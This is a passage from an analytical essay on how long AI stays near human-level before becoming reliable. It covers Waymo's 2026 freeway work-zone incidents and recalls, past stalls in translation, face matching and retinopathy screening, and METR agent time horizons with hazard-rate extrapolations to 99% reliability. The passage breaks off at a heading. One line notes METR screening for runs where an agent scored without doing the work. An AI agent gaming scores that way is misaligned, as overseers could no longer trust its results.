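Assistants can also fail in ways that the car cannot correct. Koopman gives the example of an assistant who wrongly tells a car whether a traffic light is red. An assistant who sees only the live view may not know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. When many cars need help at once, they may have to wait for it. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo said that a surge of requests from its cars caused delays that added to the congestion.

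To judge the AI alone, we would need to know how often cars ask for help and what they would have done without an answer. We can't learn either from crash reports. Teoh and colleagues found that federal records listed Waymo's cars as having no operator and those of its former rival Cruise as having a remote one, even though Waymo also uses remote assistants. Karpathy told Patel that the industry had mostly moved the person out of sight rather than removing them, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

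### Closed freeway lanes

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had entered closed construction zones on freeways more than a dozen times. Some of the cars had driven past signs closing the ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides and issued a recall, as Brittany Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. For a software fault, a recall means a formal notice of the defect and an update to fix it.

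The failures resumed after the cars returned to the freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, police were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic when a Waymo pulled onto the shoulder and tried to pass them.

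On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Only five of its operating areas had offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars continued to run on city streets.

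Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no final fix for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways.

These failures fit the long-tail account closely. Workers can close a lane with cones, barrels, signs, parked trucks or a combination of these, and whatever Waymo changed in June did not cover enough of the possibilities. Koopman cites a similar case in which a school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, but the effort failed. Flooded roads led to another recall earlier in 2026.

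The failures were also rare. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so the 11 incidents in 40 days are about one per 2 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 170 years to cover that distance. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, since most of the driving is on city streets. People enter closed lanes too, but nobody can tell how much worse the cars are without a human rate for the same mistake.

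None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury, so they would add no crashes to Waymo's safety analysis even if it covered freeways, but they could have killed a road worker. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run much the same software, so the fleet can repeat a mistake such as entering a closed lane on the same day, as Waymo's did on 9 November.

### What other companies publish

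Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no driverless mileage. They found 41 reportable crashes for Cruise's driverless cars and 64 for Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from those numbers which company's cars were safer.

Tesla's evidence is also hard to compare because its crash statistics mostly cover customers who watch the road while the software drives, so they measure the software and the person together. The company reported hardly any autonomous test miles to California because it classed its system as driver assistance. When it opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car and could stop it. Miles driven that way count as testing, much like Google's before 2015.

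Chinese operators, including Baidu and Pony.ai, run large driverless services and announce how many rides they give and how far their cars travel. American crash-reporting rules do not apply to those services, and total distance cannot show that the cars are safe without a count of their crashes and a crash rate for human drivers in comparable conditions. For now, almost all the evidence that driverless cars can be safer than people comes from one company.

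### Why did it take so long?

Regulation is another possible cause of the delay, besides rare errors. Yudkowsky argues that governments can hold back driverless cars that already work, and California's freeway ban gives this some support. But the ban came after the errors, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states without being ordered to. Arizona is a better test because it let companies run driverless cars with few conditions. Regulation can hardly explain why Waymo's service in Phoenix still took four years to reach 20 million driverless miles a year.

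Cost may explain more of the slow growth in driverless fleets. In 2018, Waymo made agreements for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars, yet its fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. Karpathy told Patel that the fleet was small because the cars lost money. A company that trusted its cars everywhere might still keep its fleet small for that reason. Remote assistants, support staff and expensive sensors add to the cost, and some of that spending exists only to manage rare errors, so cost and reliability overlap as causes.

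Restricting cars to mapped service areas also slows expansion. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), so each new city requires preparation. The same restriction keeps the cars away from situations they might handle badly, so some of the long tail remains on roads where they do not drive.

Driverless cars are also limited by their onboard computers, which must react in a fraction of a second on limited power and cannot wait for a larger model in a data centre to respond. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for full self-driving. Developers may therefore have had better driving software than they could run in a car, though no public figures show how much better.

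The public tolerates fewer deaths from machines than from people. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

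How reliable driverless cars must be depends on how many errors the public tolerates, and rare errors determine how long companies take to reach that level. A more forgiving public would have had driverless cars sooner with the same technology. We cannot say exactly how much of the delay each cause explains, but rare errors clearly account for a substantial part of it. Google's test drivers were still preventing collisions in 2015, and Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes in 2026.

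### Is driving solved?

In October 2025, Karpathy said that self-driving was nowhere near done, by which he meant that people still needed driving licences. Koopman thinks that robotaxis cannot operate generally without remote assistants and will not be able to for a long time. However, in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

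These positions are compatible, because one is about driving anywhere and the other is about driving in Waymo's service areas. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) disputes the second position, arguing in January that even this narrower question was open. It is still open for deaths, but the case for doubt has become weak for injuries on city streets. Waymo and an independent institute both found that Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes, even though they counted crashes differently and used very different human crash rates for comparison.

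Whether driverless cars are still stalled near human performance depends on what counts as ordinary driving. On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars, with remote help, already injure people less often than typical drivers do. But ordinary driving also includes snow, unmapped roads and freeways. Most licensed adults can drive in all of these conditions, but Waymo's cars cannot yet. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied.

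## How long past stalls lasted

The usual examples of a stall are image recognition, speech recognition and driving. Three cases are very few to forecast from, so the table adds translation, face matching and screening for eye disease, which have good enough records. It measures each stall from the date AI matched humans on a benchmark to the date it passed some test of reliable use. No field has an ideal test, so the table states which one it uses.

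| Field | Benchmark parity | Test of reliable use | When AI passed it | Years between | Is the stall over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2012 (ordinary adults) | As accurate as people on unusual pictures | Not by 2021 | At least 9 | Not shown |
| Speech | 2017 (careful transcribers) | Severe errors as rare as people's | Not by 2026 | At least 9 | No |
| Driving | No test with a human score; first long demonstration routes in 2011 | Fewer crashes than human drivers | By 2024, on mapped city streets | About 13 | Only on those streets |
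| Translation | 2018 (professionals, single sentences) | As good as professionals on whole documents | By 2025, in most language pairs tested | About 7 | Mostly, except for unusual text |
| Face matching | 2014 (ordinary people) | As accurate as the best people on very hard photographs | By 2017 | About 3 | Yes, for pairs of photographs |
| Eye screening | 2016 (eye specialists) | Clearance by the US regulator | 2018 | About 2 | Yes, for clear images |

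### Translation

In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their program matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, asked professional translators to compare its translations with a human's. On single sentences, they judged the program's version more accurate 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On whole articles, they chose the program's version 37% of the time and the human's 52%. In one article, the program called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the headline and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next sentence. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that the names conflict. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were also translations from English,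 and translated text tends to be simpler.

People kept their lead for several more years. At WMT, an annual translation contest, annotators mark the errors in both human and machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In 2025, when the organisers picked harder texts and supplied them as whole documents, human translations were among the winners in only six of 15 language pairs, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Each human translation is one attempt, and some are poor, so these results show parity with typical professionals but are weak evidence about the best ones.

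Some rare translation failures remain. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most leading systems get wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The leading models translate "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the holders of a men's record must be men. The best model passed about 42% of the examples in the evaluation set. That score doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary text, because contributors could submit an example only if nearly all the systems they tried failed on it and their own translation passed. When other annotators scored a sample without seeing the contributors' criteria, the human translations averaged 81 out of 100 and the best model's averaged 77.

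Models passed 7% of the examples without guidance and 90% when the researchers told them what to watch for, so they usually had the skill but failed to detect the problem. Text that is hard for machines can also be hard for people. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025), professional translators did about as badly as Gemini 2.5 on texts that researchers had optimised to defeat it.

### Faces and eyes

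Face matching means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reported 98.5% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, compared with 97.5% for people. Algorithms from around that time did much worse on harder photographs. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* cites a study in which an algorithm from 2015 was 68% accurate and one from 2017 was 96% accurate. UNSW (2018) announced that the most advanced algorithms of 2015 to 2017 were as accurate as the best people on extremely difficult pairs.

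The stall was short partly because people are bad at this task. The average person gets 10% to 30% of judgements about unfamiliar faces wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. A program needs at most one nine of reliability (90% accuracy) to match that. Human drivers crash so rarely that a self-driving car must eliminate much rarer errors to match them. How long a stall lasts therefore depends on how reliable people are at the task, as well as on how fast the technology improves.

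NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people. In a later round, the leading algorithm missed at most about 1% of true matches in five of eight tests, but 7% to 17% in the other three. Without human scores in the same conditions, we can't tell whether people would have done better. According to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, people remain involved because they can judge when automated matching is unsuitable and because someone has to handle the cases where it fails.

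Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that in late 2016 a Google algorithm matched eye specialists at detecting it in photographs. The algorithm caught 97.5% of cases and correctly identified 93.4% of healthy eyes. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the US regulator authorized a different program in 2018, after a trial with 900 patients. In the trial, that program caught 87.2% of cases and correctly identified 90.7% of patients without the disease.

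Clearance is a weak test of reliability. Even a perfect record on 900 patients would show only that the program fails less than about once in 300. In a Thai study, a program matched specialists but rejected 8% to 39% of the images as too poor to grade. When a program rejects images, someone else has to assess the difficult patients. If reliable use means grading everyone who comes to the clinic, the stall has lasted ten years rather than two and has not ended.

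### How the definition changes the length

In other fields, the length of the stall depends just as much on the choice of dates. Self-driving cars took about 13 years to get from Google's demonstration routes to a better crash record than human drivers, but only about four years if the count starts when Waymo opened its public service in 2020. If reliable driving has to include freeways and snow, the stall has lasted 15 years so far. If parity requires matching the human crash rate, cars reach parity and reliability at the same time, so there is no stall.

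In speech recognition, the stall lasted about five years if average accuracy in a commercial service is enough, and longer only if severe errors count separately. In image recognition, models first matched trained people under fairer labels in 2020, and counting from then reduces the stall's known minimum length from nine years to one. In translation, the stall disappears if whole documents are required at both its start and its end, but it has lasted eight years so far if human performance on unusual text is required.

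Much of a stall's length therefore comes from the difference between the benchmark and the job. Anyone forecasting the length of a stall in research has to specify which test marks its start, because the stall would be much longer if measured from a science quiz than from a realistic research project.

### Crossing the human range

The research group AI Impacts instead measured how long AI took to get from beginner level to the level of the best humans.

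| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, already near specialists | 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Several of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the crossing in 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. Ending it with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion would shorten it to 40 years, though winning one match does not prove greater strength overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers beginner level partly from a 1956 television demonstration. It ends the crossing with a match in which the program drew six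 games before the champion withdrew through illness.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date of the crossing on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the end date on a win over a strong professional who was not the world's best player. Johnson says the crossing for retinopathy took about ten years, but the dates on the same page are twenty years apart, and the earliest program already performed close to the level of specialists.

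Crossing time is how long AI takes to go from matching weaker people to matching stronger ones, usually on average performance. A stall is a delay in matching the same people as conditions become more varied. The two can differ greatly in length. On ImageNet, programs went from the scores of untrained people to those of trained people in three years, but after more than a decade they have not shown human reliability. A slow crossing in chess is therefore not evidence that rare errors caused a delay.

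Crossing times are still relevant to OpenAI's plan, which depends on having time between AI that is useful for research and AI that people can no longer supervise. The nearest equivalent to that period is the time AI takes to go from professional to champion level. Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from their results. A beginner has about 800, a professional about 2,200, and the top player in 2006 had 2,851. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. At that pace, the 651 points from professional to champion would take about 15 years.

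Go programs passed through the professional range much faster, in under two years compared with about 15 for the other game of this kind. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as of September 2015. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses that win to date the end of the crossing.

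### Grace's argument for a slow crossing

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts argued against the idea that AI will go from ordinary human ability to Einstein's almost at once. Grace pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players, and backgammon programs spent about two. The clearest cases of AI passing quickly through the human range were in easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. If most skills improve gradually and reach human level at different times, a system that combines many of them should improve gradually too. Grace was not sure that a more general method would be faster, so expected general AI to take some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research.

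She also gave two reasons why general AI might differ. Progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from faster computers, while progress in general AI could come from better algorithms or more training data. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading chess program's recent gains came from computing power and the rest from better software. Those gains came after programs had surpassed people, so they do not settle what got programs past human level, but they show that much of a chess program's progress can come from software.

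Her other reason is that human ways of thinking may benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. A chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware doubles. For people, Grace started from brain size. Its standard deviation is about 10%, so doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so that change corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. On a rough guess, that adds 300 Elo points. A system that gained 300 points per doubling would cover the 2,000 points from beginner to champion in about seven doublings, while a chess program whose software stayed the same would need 33 to 67. Grace called each of the correlations "problematic but nevertheless suggestive".

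A commenter on Grace's article raised an objection that seems stronger to me. The best chess players are highly trained as well as talented, so the gap between a beginner and a champion doesn't show how widely people differ in general ability. The commenter compared this to taking a language model trained on general text and training it further on British history. Its history scores would rise a lot, by an amount that might have taken AI twenty years to gain, but the underlying general model would hardly change.

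ImageNet fits this objection, because the human range there came largely from practice and programs crossed it in three years. General models also train on the written record of nearly every field, so they may acquire much of an expert's training along with general ability. However, a forecast about AI research has to be about trained performance, because nobody plans to assign alignment work to untrained people, even talented ones. Chess remains relevant if research skill depends on long practice that written material does not capture.

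### Why only the average may look human

In 2017, Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, tried to explain why AI spent so long in the range of human ability, which ought to be narrow. One explanation, from Grace, is that harmful mutations make people vary widely in ability even if turning an ordinary brain into a brilliant one would take little engineering. In the same way, breaking a random part makes a machine worse without showing how hard the machine was to improve. Alexander thought this explanation left too much unexplained.

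He also suggested that brains are poorly suited to chess, like a powerful gaming computer that can do arithmetic only through a calculator built inside Minecraft. Weak players would then be near the bottom of the scale, and the human range would cover most of it. But driving relies on sight and movement, which brains handle extremely well, and Alexander's impression, for which he gave no crash data, was that driverless cars had stalled in the human range too. Google's cars were probably still below typical human level in 2015, so driving may not have been an example of a long stay within that range.

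Alexander's most useful suggestion for judging a stall is that a system can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car may react faster than any human driver and never get lost, but mishandle ice or an animal in the road. Its crash rate could be close to an average person's even though no part of its driving is average. Chess had a similar period, when people could still exploit the weaknesses of programs that were stronger than they were overall.

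Alexander still found it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out within the human range. One of his readers answered a related puzzle by saying that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. If so, near-human averages are common partly because of which tasks people choose to compare.

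The remaining explanation was that the human range really is wide, so that an average person is as far below Einstein as a mouse is below the average person. Steady progress would then take a long time to cross that range. But evolution produced human intelligence quickly, which suggested to Alexander that intelligence might be easy to scale up after a certain point.

Uneven abilities make a stall less useful for safety than its length suggests. A system whose average performance looks human-level may already do some parts of a job too well for any supervisor to check, while still needing help with others. The stall ends when the system's weakest essential ability catches up. One new method could make that happen quickly, in which case average performance would give developers little warning.

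### What the sample leaves out

People remember driverless cars because they took so long. Suppose ten fields had stalls of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8, 10 and 12 years, and people recalled only those longer than five. They would remember three stalls averaging 10 years, while all ten would average 4.4. Arithmetic rarely appears in discussions of stalls, since computers became reliable at it without staying near human performance for long. Translation, face matching and eye screening are in the table because researchers compared programs with people at those tasks, so they are not a random sample either.

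Unfinished stalls cause the opposite error. Leaving them out of the table would exclude the longest cases because they are long, and the average of the remaining three (translation, faces and eyes) would be four years. The average of all the stalls is unknown until the unfinished ones end, but the median can already be calculated if we leave out driving, which has no parity date. The remaining lengths are 2, 3, 7, at least 9 and at least 9 years, so the median is 7 years however long the last two turn out to be. If the test includes human performance on unusual text, translation is also unfinished and the median is at least 8 years.

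Fields also differed in money and computing power. A reader of Slate Star Codex argued that car developers could not rely on ever faster computers as chess programmers had. Much of the delay in retinopathy screening may have been a wait for the right method. The 1996 program caught 88% of cases and cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while one from 2007 caught 86% and cleared 77%. The two programs were tested on different images, so the comparison is loose, but published results show little steady improvement before Google's jump in 2016. Spreading that gain evenly over twenty years would be misleading.

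Most of these cases also predate large general models. Developers of the older systems built a separate program for each task and had to deal with each field's unusual cases in turn. A general model can draw on what it has learned elsewhere. Human translations still ranked first in most WMT comparisons in 2022 and 2023. By 2025, the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, which beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. This suggests that stalls may now end sooner, although Kocmi and colleagues found that leading systems still had trouble with non-standard text, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

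The cases suggest that stalls last from about two years to more than thirteen, with a median of around seven or eight under the table's definitions. Stalls could also be shorter, because quick successes are under-represented, or much longer, because several stalls have not ended. The cases are few and nearly all involve narrow tasks, so they fit a forecast that AI will stay near human level in research for three years about as well as a forecast of ten.

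## Tests of AI agents on research and engineering tasks

Most of the known stalls are on narrow tasks. For research, the closest evidence is how often AI agents succeed at research and engineering tasks. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents, runs the best-known tests of this kind and publishes the length of task that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time. Anyone who wants to leave research to AI needs to know the length at a success rate of 99% or better, and has to extrapolate to estimate it.

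### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If two people take one hour each and a third takes eight, the task counts as two hours long.

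An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study. The model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which makes *b* almost exactly 1.

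A 59-minute horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people also start each task without knowing the project, like new hires or freelancers, so an employee who knows it might need much less than 59 minutes. The tasks have clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

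An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from a fixed set of tasks that it could not do. Running it again on those tasks would not help, but a user who learned which ones they were could avoid them.

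### Horizons reached in 2026

Early in 2026, agents began to exceed what METR's tests could measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 already passed most of them. In May, METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

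In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The older results fit that pace, since going from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 requires a doubling about every 3.7 months. In January, Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the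 horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year.

If the 80% horizon is still a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours completes ten-hour tasks 80% of the time. The early study found that the two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days. Growing fourfold takes two doublings, so at the current pace the 80% horizon reaches any given length about seven months after the 50% horizon does.

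The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's sample of people was consistently slow or fast, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37 hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

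The measured growth rate may also be biased. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

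### Work that needs judgment

METR's longest horizons come from tasks where software can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error, rewarding whatever passes the check. This training is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment.

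In one task, models designed new tests of AI that METR's researchers might use, and the researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also says that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than being ready for use. Either way, the scores rose a good deal in a year. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

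Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June. On an open-ended research task, METR saw it focus on the wrong measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. An agent that makes this kind of mistake can carry out every later step correctly and still produce useless work. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found the newer Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but again thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

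The research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks.

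Judgment tasks are too few to support a trend line. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal). A forecast based on time horizons therefore mostly covers the part of research that can be checked.

### From 50% to 99%

Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, and cannot recover once it has failed. This chance is its hazard rate. The formula is the one for a long chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon *T* is the agent's half-life:

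chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

An agent that has an even chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 99% horizon, we set the chance of success to 0.99 and solve for *t*:

*t* = *T* × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ *T* / 69

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably, has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could complete 35-minute tasks 99% of the time.

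Human results did not follow this curve. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would imply about 0.4% success at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Their success rate at that length was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their earlier mistakes.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about AI as well. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. Engineers use this distribution for parts whose risk of breaking changes with age. It adds one number to the formula, the shape *k*:

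chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises during the task if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. Ord was convinced because the estimate of *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Most models were near 0.6, while people were at about 0.37. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because an extra parameter always lets a curve fit at least as well.

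With a shape of 0.6 and a 16-hour horizon, an agent has a 12% chance of failing in the first hour of human work. If it gets through that hour, its chance of failing in the second is 6.5%, and by the sixteenth it is 2.6%. With a constant failure rate, the chance would be 4.2% in every hour. The agent is better at very long tasks than Ord's original model predicted, with a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task instead of 6%. But it is worse at short tasks, and its 99% horizon shrinks to *T*/1,160, about 50 seconds.

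### Why the hazard rate falls

Agents make some mistakes mainly at the start of a task. An agent that misreads its instructions, as Mythos 5 sometimes did, has in effect failed in the first minute, however long the task is. Once an agent has understood the task and chosen a workable approach, it has already avoided several common failures.

The failure rate can also fall because the tasks are of different kinds. Suppose there are equally many tasks of two kinds, and each hour agents fail half of the remaining tasks of one kind and 5% of the other. They fail 27.5% of all tasks in the first hour. Most of those are the hard kind, so the remaining tasks are easier on average, and only 20.5% of them fail in the second hour. By the fifth hour the rate is 8%, even though each task's chance of failing in a given hour hasn't changed. GPT-5 always failed a third of its tasks and always passed another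 third, which suggests that a good part of the measured decline comes from this mixing.

The same reasoning applies to people. METR's contractors differed in skill, and Ord pointed out that when the members of a group have constant but different hazard rates, the group's overall rate falls over time. The low shape parameter of 0.37 for humans could therefore reflect people's ability to recover from mistakes, differences in skill, or both.

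METR's scores do not record when an agent went wrong. Hamilton's curve is based on comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and treating the difference as what happens when one task continues. Fithian found almost no difference in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so neither a constant hazard rate nor a curve with a shape of 0.6 describes that part of the range well. An agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on 46% of 30-minute tasks with a constant hazard rate, and on 77% with a shape of 0.6.

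Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. It had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, which is what a lower shape parameter, closer to that of humans, would produce. Yet its estimated shape parameter was similar to those of other models. Ord tentatively attributed this to noise, because there is little data on any one model.

### How long the lag would last

As models improved over the years, the hazard rate fell by about the same proportion at every point in a task, so the shape of the hazard curve hardly changed. If that continues, all of an agent's horizons will double together. A 99% horizon that is 69 times shorter than today's 50% horizon would then need 6.1 doublings to reach it, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. One that is 1,160 times shorter would need 10.2 doublings, or 37 months.

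| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Months to reach 16 hours | Task length, shape 0.6 | Months to reach 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 6 | 2.4 hours | 10 |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 10 | 42 minutes | 16 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 22 | 50 seconds | 37 |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 34 | 1 second | 57 |

The table assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours today. For tasks of a fixed length, each further nine of reliability takes 12 months with a constant hazard rate and 20 months with a shape parameter of 0.6. Karpathy's recollection of self-driving at Tesla works out to about two years per nine, which is close to the 20 months on the more pessimistic curve. Ord's original estimate for 99% was about four years, mainly because horizons were then doubling only every seven months.

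A lag of two to three years is shorter than most of the past stalls, but agents change a lot in that time. With a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent that can do 16-hour tasks at 99% has a 50% horizon 1,160 times longer, which is more than nine years of full-time work. Even with a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon would be about half a year. Throughout the lag, the agent's weakness on short tasks would have kept it unreliable by human standards, while the projects it could complete some of the time grew far beyond what a person could do alone. OpenAI's plan needs people to supervise the system during this period, and a project that would take a person nine years is very hard to check.

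Both calculations depend on the shape staying fixed. If developers got agents to check their instructions before starting, early failures would fall faster than late ones, and short tasks would become reliable sooner. The doubling time could also change, as it has once before. If it went back to seven months, the lags for 99% would be 43 and 71 months.

### Why there is no measured 99% horizon

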